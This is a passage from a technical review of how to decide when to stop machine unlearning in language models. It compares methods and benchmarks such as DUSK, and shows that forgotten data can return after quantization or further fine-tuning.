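| GPT-Neo model | Outliers, ordinary | Outliers, selective | Dialogue, ordinary | Dialogue, selective | Minutes, ordinary | Minutes, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 9 | 12 |
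| 1.3 billion | 9.4 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 20 | 29 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.6 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 23 | 29 |

Selective ascent left far fewer outliers and damaged dialogue ability less, but runs took between a quarter and a half longer. It didn't always preserve more ability, though. When Bărbulescu and Triantafillou removed only eight passages from the smallest model, the dialogue score was 3.2 with selective ascent and 5.2 with ordinary ascent.

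Bărbulescu and Triantafillou point out that passages can share phrases, so unlearning one can change how well the model remembers another. The result of removing each passage completely before starting the next therefore depends on the order. Thirty-two passages can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, too many to search for the best one. Rechecking the whole forget set after every epoch avoids this search.

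Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learn while Unlearn*, decide when to drop a passage from the forget set by checking how the model continues it. They give the model 50 tokens of the passage and compare its continuation with the true one, using two scores that normally run from 0 to 1. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore uses another language model to compare meaning. They drop the passage once its BLEU score is below 0.01 and its BERTScore is below 0.3.

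Tang and colleagues chose these thresholds from the scores they observed. The BLEU limit fell in a natural gap between 10⁻⁷⁸ and 0.0159, where there were no scores. The BERTScore limit is harder to defend, because only 2% of outputs scored below 0.3. Models that had collapsed under plain gradient ascent, some of them repeating a single word, averaged between 0.27 and 0.30. Models trained with the new method still wrote fluent text and averaged about 0.53. A model may therefore have to write near-gibberish for a passage before the rule drops that passage, and for most passages this probably never happened.

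Tang and colleagues still used averages to decide when to end the whole run, stopping once average extraction likelihood was below 4.99% and average memorization accuracy was below 59.94%. They attribute these limits to Jang and colleagues, whose memorization accuracy target for the smallest GPT-Neo was 29.94%, about half as high. The runs took between 21 and 33 epochs, and average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the original. However, the method also trains on similar text and penalises changes to the model's outputs on it, so we can't tell how much dropping passages helped preserve accuracy.

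Neither rule measures how probable each text would be under a retrained model. Hayes and colleagues tested a rule that does, using the random strings and PaLM 2. They calculated each string's average log probability in models that had not been trained on it. At each step, they trained only on the strings that were still above their own averages, and they stopped once more than half no longer were. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

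The rule failed because dropping a string from training didn't protect it from further change. Many strings kept becoming less likely after being dropped, probably because the model was learning to give every random string a high loss. Random strings may be an extreme case because they resemble each other so closely, and a mixture of emails and program code might interfere less. But the same interference pushed many of H2DF's examples past their upper limit, so a rule for individual records would at least need to keep checking dropped records and restore any that went too far.

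### What would settle the question

The experiments so far show that an average match can be misleading. They don't show whether a better comparison, with matched unseen records and separate checks on each forgotten one, would reliably agree with retraining. A developer could test this on a fine-tuning task small enough to repeat many times:

1. Set aside a random sample of records before any training, to serve as the comparison group.
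2. Train many models on random halves of the rest, so that each record is missing from about half of them.
3. Unlearn records from the models that saw them, and let the proposed rule choose when to stop.
4. For each record, compare the unlearned models with those that never saw it.

A match with unseen data would be good evidence of forgetting for that task if nearly all records matched in the runs that the rule accepted. If many didn't, the rule would be unsafe even with a good average.

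Using random halves keeps the number of training runs from growing with the number of records. With 256 models, about 128 have seen any given record and 128 haven't. An average over 128 models has a standard error of about 9% of the standard deviation between models, compared with 32% for an average over ten. Hayes and colleagues could train only ten models of each kind to build their attack on PaLM 2, yet that experiment produced 2,400 models in total. The check on the comparison group that Gulati and Wunder use takes far less computation, with three short retraining runs for each model and collection, but it only tests the average.

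This experiment is too expensive to run on pretraining data. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so 256 runs would cost over $25 billion. A developer would have to assume that a rule tested on fine-tuning data also works for pretraining data. A pretraining text may have many near-copies elsewhere in the corpus, and a developer who couldn't find them all wouldn't know which unseen texts to compare it with.

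## Do the model's outputs show that the data are gone?

Apart from certified unlearning, nearly all of these stopping rules rely on the model's current outputs (its losses, its predictions or the text it writes). An unlearned model would pass if it gave the same outputs as a retrained one on every prompt the developer tried. But its weights may still hold the forgotten text, with a small change that keeps it from appearing. How much that matters depends on why the developer wanted to unlearn the data.

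### Two different goals

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use "unlearning" for two goals. Removal means producing a model like one retrained without a specified forget set. Suppression means stopping the model from producing certain outputs. They would reserve "unlearning" for removal, but they accept suppression as a useful goal that needs its own name and tests.

Sometimes a developer only wants suppression. A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to help with bomb-making has no list of training records to delete and no retrained model to match, and must instead decide how much to withhold, such as only the instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. If people can reach the model only through a service whose operator controls the weights, they get only its outputs. A stopping rule based on outputs then measures the right thing, as long as the tests resemble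 what users will ask.

Someone who asks for a record to be deleted is asking for it to be removed from the model, not only kept out of its outputs. A suppressed record may reappear if the developer publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further. Hazardous knowledge may return in the same way, so a developer who only wants to suppress it still needs the suppression to last.

Scores based on failed answers can also mislead in both directions. A model that refuses every question about the forget set will score lower than a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. If unlearning blocks only the questions in that dataset, the model may keep the general mathematical skill it learned from the solutions. A retrained model might lack that skill, so a developer who tested only the original questions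 would stop too early.

### Forgotten wording, remembered facts

*DUSK*, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), separates the wording of a document from the facts in it. It has five documents about 120 invented professors. Each document describes the same 60 professors in its own style, such as an interview or a list, and adds 12 who appear in no other document. A model that unlearns one document should lose that document's wording and the facts about its 12 unique professors, but keep the facts about the 60 shared ones.

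Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on all five documents and tested nine unlearning methods. They stopped each run at the first epoch in which the score on facts unique to the retained documents fell below 70. The table shows five of the methods, including RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction. All scores run from 0 to 100 except the privacy score, which is defined as in MUSE, so positive values mean over-forgetting.

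| Model | Epoch kept | Verbatim overlap | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | −100.0 |
| Retrained | – | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 86.1 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 3 | 26.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 128.0 |
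| NPO | 3 | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | −45.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 4 | 29.9 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 33.0 |
| RMU | 30 | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | −98.6 |

Seven of the nine methods reproduced less of the forgotten document's wording than the retrained model did. But all nine still answered far more questions about the document's unique professors, scoring between 24.3 and 55.1, compared with 5.2 for the retrained model. A developer who stopped unlearning once verbatim overlap fell to the retrained model's level would have left many of the facts in the model.

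Running gradient ascent for longer might not have helped. It had already gone well past the retrained model on the membership test and lost about half of the shared facts, yet it still scored 24.3 on the facts it was meant to forget. More epochs would probably lower that score but worsen the other two results, and fewer epochs would do the opposite. If so, no stopping point on that run matches the retrained model on all three measures.

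The stopping rule was meant to compare methods at similar levels of retained knowledge, but the levels were only roughly similar. At the first epoch with a score below 70, some methods had dropped to about 51, while plain NPO had dropped only to 69.6. Part of the difference in forgetting between methods is therefore due to how far each one fell below 70. This doesn't affect the comparison with the retrained model, which forgot far more and still scored 84.8.

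### Text that could be learned from the forget set

DUSK's questions ask for facts that the forgotten document states. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, went further and looked at text that a model could have learned from the forget set but that doesn't repeat it. They built this text in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Generate sentences and rephrase them repeatedly, favouring words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely and moving the sentences away from the forget set in the model's internal representation.
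3. Keep only fluent sentences that are still far from the forget set and that fine-tuning made clearly more likely.

They then applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, to three models with three forget sets: a fantasy novel, a collection of toxic comments and a dataset on biological weapons. This gave 18 unlearned models. For each one, they computed seven common measures of forgetting, including loss and three membership tests, on both the forget set and the derived sentences. They called a measure inconsistent if its averages on the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation.

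Of the 126 comparisons, 77 (61.1%) were inconsistent. In 68 of those 77, the derived sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set. The result depended heavily on the data: 38 of 42 comparisons were inconsistent for the novel, 22 for the biological data and 17 for the comments. None of the seven measures was consistent in every comparison.

These figures don't show how much knowledge remained after unlearning. Jia and colleagues compared the two sets of text only after unlearning, and sentences written by a model may have been easier for it to predict even before unlearning. They also had no retrained model for comparison. In a preliminary experiment they used fan fiction based on the novel, but the original model had trained on that fan fiction too, so a model retrained without the novel would still have learned from it.

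Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. Jia and colleagues say they aim to remove knowledge for copyright or safety reasons, and that deleting records for privacy is a separate problem. A developer who has promised to remove everything the model could learn from a novel should worry if the model still predicts derived text well. If the developer promised only to delete the novel, this is not necessarily a failure, because a model retrained without the novel should also predict that text well wherever other sources support it.

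### Rounding the weights

The experiments on derived text and on DUSK changed the questions, not the unlearned model. A more direct test changes the model without giving it new information. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that also protect the knowledge a model should keep, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantization, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits.

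The table shows some of their results on the MUSE news articles. Each cell gives the score at full precision and then at four bits.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 | −99.8 → −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 | 0.0 → −2.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 40.4 → 24.5 |
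| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 | 87.1 → −99.1 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 | 14.5 → −71.6 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 | 107.2 → −99.8 |

The scores of the retrained model, which serves as the control, hardly rose after rounding. Rounding therefore doesn't create knowledge of the articles, and the unlearned models must still have held it. Rounding also repaired some of the damage from unlearning. With NPO alone, the score for retained knowledge rose from zero to 27.9. Both the recovery of the articles and the repair make sense if rounding mostly returned the weights to their values before unlearning. The model trained with plain gradient ascent stayed at zero on every measure of knowledge, but only because the training had ruined it.

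Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the size of the weight changes. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a fixed step,

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N − 1).

In their illustration, the largest weight is 200, so the rounding step is 25 at four bits and about 1.56 at eight. A weight in the middle of its interval has to move by 12.5 to change its four-bit value but only 0.78 to change its eight-bit value, and weights closer to a boundary need to move less. If the weights are spread evenly within their intervals, a change of 1 alters about 4% of the four-bit values and 64% of the eight-bit ones. Developers tend to keep the changes small during unlearning to protect the rest of the model. These experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the original training of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

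The eight-bit results fit this explanation, since they stayed close to those at full precision. Two four-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounding gave much the same results as simple rounding.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the recovery with larger updates. They raised the learning rate tenfold and changed only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. With these changes, gradient ascent with retain training left no verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books at either precision. But the changes also cut the model's score on a test of truthful answers from 35.1 to 0.2 and its score on general factual questions from 6.7 to zero. NPO with retain training did better, though its retained knowledge score fell from 57.0 to 46.1. The results depended strongly on the settings.

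Work from 2026 confirms the problem but suggests that some methods avoid it. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same four-bit failure in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, while eight-bit results were generally close to full precision. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery above 80% in some settings and reduces it by requiring a minimum change in the model's logits, so that the update survives rounding. *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal representations. Forgotten knowledge didn't return consistently at either precision, although four-bit storage reduced general ability somewhat. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can change slightly without much effect on the forget-set results. It reports a gap between retained and forgotten knowledge up to 8.0% better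 than Zhang and colleagues achieved with larger updates.

MASC also held up fairly well, even though its stopping condition limits only verbatim reproduction. When Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded the unlearned model's weights to four bits, its score for forgotten knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on the news articles, still below the retrained model's score, and fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on the books. In most of these studies, researchers tested their own method, so the results show that recovery is avoidable in some settings but not which method is most reliable.

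For a stopping rule, the privacy scores matter most. On these scores, gradient ascent with retain training had gone far past the retrained model at full precision, but at four bits it was almost as exposed as the original model. A checkpoint could pass Gulati and Wunder's proposed joint audit and still fail it after rounding, so the developer has to test the version that will be released.

### Recovery after further training

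Further training can also bring back forgotten data, even if that training has an unrelated purpose. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on fictional authors. A model had stopped producing certain names, but it produced them again after fine-tuning on similar questions about other authors.

This is stronger evidence than recovery after further training on the forgotten data. A retrained model would learn those data too if trained on them, so quick relearning doesn't by itself show that anything remained in the weights. But a retrained model could hardly give names that were in neither its original training data nor the new data. Training on other authors, like rounding, supplies none of the missing facts, so the model must have kept them.

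Li and colleagues point out that a model may resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything, so they test each model on new tasks as well as on the forgotten data. Their method, a defence added after ordinary unlearning, trains the model to keep the forgotten answers suppressed under simulated later updates. During this training, it also compares the model's behaviour on retained data with that of a second model that has received the same updates.

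Across TOFU and a second benchmark, this lowered recovery by about 30 points on average after training on some of the forgotten data, and by 9.9 points after training on other data. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. Li and colleagues then tried a version in which the second model didn't receive the updates. Recovery stayed about as low, so the two versions would have looked about equal on relearning alone, but the model learned new tasks less well than it had before they added any defence.

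Li and colleagues choose which checkpoint to release by briefly training copies of the saved checkpoints on new tasks and comparing how well they learn. This is the only selection step among these studies that tests how well a model can still learn. It takes more computation than checking a loss, and it protects the ability to learn without measuring how much of the forget set is left.

### Measuring the delay

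Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn the speed of relearning into a score. They reason that a model that has kept something about the data will learn them again faster, even if its present error looks the same as that of a model that has kept nothing. The score adds up the model's excess error over the whole course of relearning:

delay = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of (error on the forget set after t steps − lowest reachable error) dt.

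Nobody can train for infinitely many steps, so they sum the excess error from step 0 to step K. A larger total means slower relearning, and they recommend making it as large as possible.

Their theory assumes that relearning always ends at the best possible weights, whatever the starting point. It also assumes a convex loss, and that the ratio between the loss's greatest and least curvature never rises during training. For gradient descent they then prove that

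delay ≤ (greatest curvature / least curvature) × (current forget-set loss − lowest loss).

The proof assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't cover language models. The bound also limits only how slow relearning can be. A developer who wants to promise that the data won't return quickly needs a limit on how fast relearning can be, and the theorem's only such limit is that the delay can't be negative.

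The score also does not distinguish a high starting loss from slow relearning. Suppose one model starts with an excess loss of 2.0, which halves at every step. Another starts at 0.4, which falls by a tenth at every step. Both have a delay of 4.0, but after five steps the first model's excess is down to 0.06 and the second's is still 0.24. A longer run of gradient ascent could therefore raise the delay by raising the starting loss, even if the model relearned as quickly as before. Dividing the delay by the starting excess would separate the two cases, giving 2 for the first model and 10 for the second.

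Tran and Woo designed an unlearning method to increase this delay. It combines gradient ascent and retain training with small random changes to the weights, and it shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They report that it did better than existing methods on both their score and standard measures, for classification and image generation. The standard measures are the more independent check because they based the method on their own score.

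Using the delay as a stopping rule would take a lot of computation. Each checkpoint needs its own relearning run on a copy of the model, so measuring 50 checkpoints with K = 20 takes 1,000 training steps, twenty times as many as an unlearning run of 50 steps. Tran and Woo prove that the error from stopping at K shrinks exponentially as K grows, but the rate depends on how fast the model relearns. The models that best resist relearning therefore need the longest runs to measure accurately. In the example that loses a tenth of its excess per step, stopping after 20 steps misses about 11% of the total delay. If a model lost only a hundredth per step, stopping there would miss 81%, and reducing the error to 10% would take about 230 steps.

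The relearning delay also needs a baseline. A language model retrained without a news article already knows English and probably a good deal about the events, so it would learn the article quickly. If the goal is removal, the unlearned model should relearn the article at the same speed as the retrained model. A much longer delay would suggest over-forgetting or a loss of the ability to learn. A developer who wants lasting suppression may prefer the longest possible delay, but then has to check that the model can still learn new tasks, as Li and colleagues do. Without a retrained model, the nearest substitute is to measure how fast the unlearned model learns similar unseen text, which again raises the problem of finding a fair comparison group.

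### Would a longer run help?

The rounding experiments don't directly test whether unlearning for longer would prevent recovery, because Zhang and colleagues set the length of each run in advance, at ten epochs for the news articles and five for the books. The experiments do show that stronger forgetting in the outputs isn't enough to prevent it. Judging by the privacy scores in the table, NPO with retain training over-forgot the most at full precision, yet it was as exposed as the original model after rounding.

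The effect of rounding seems to depend on how far the weights move, and extra steps don't always move them much. In the logistic regression result for NPO, the distance from the original weights grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If large models behave similarly, a developer could double the length of an NPO run and still leave most weights inside their old rounding intervals. Gradient ascent keeps moving the weights, but the model usually collapses before they leave those intervals. The larger updates that Zhang and colleagues tried did resist rounding, but they reduced general ability by amounts that varied a great deal between methods.

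A direct test would be to round every saved checkpoint from one run to four bits and score it alongside the full-precision version and a retrained model. If the rounded checkpoints' scores moved steadily towards the retrained model's while retained knowledge held up, longer unlearning would be removing more of the data's influence. If they stayed near the original model's until the model being unlearned collapsed, no stopping step on that run would have been safe. Rounding needs no further training, so this test would take far less computation than measuring the relearning delay at each checkpoint.
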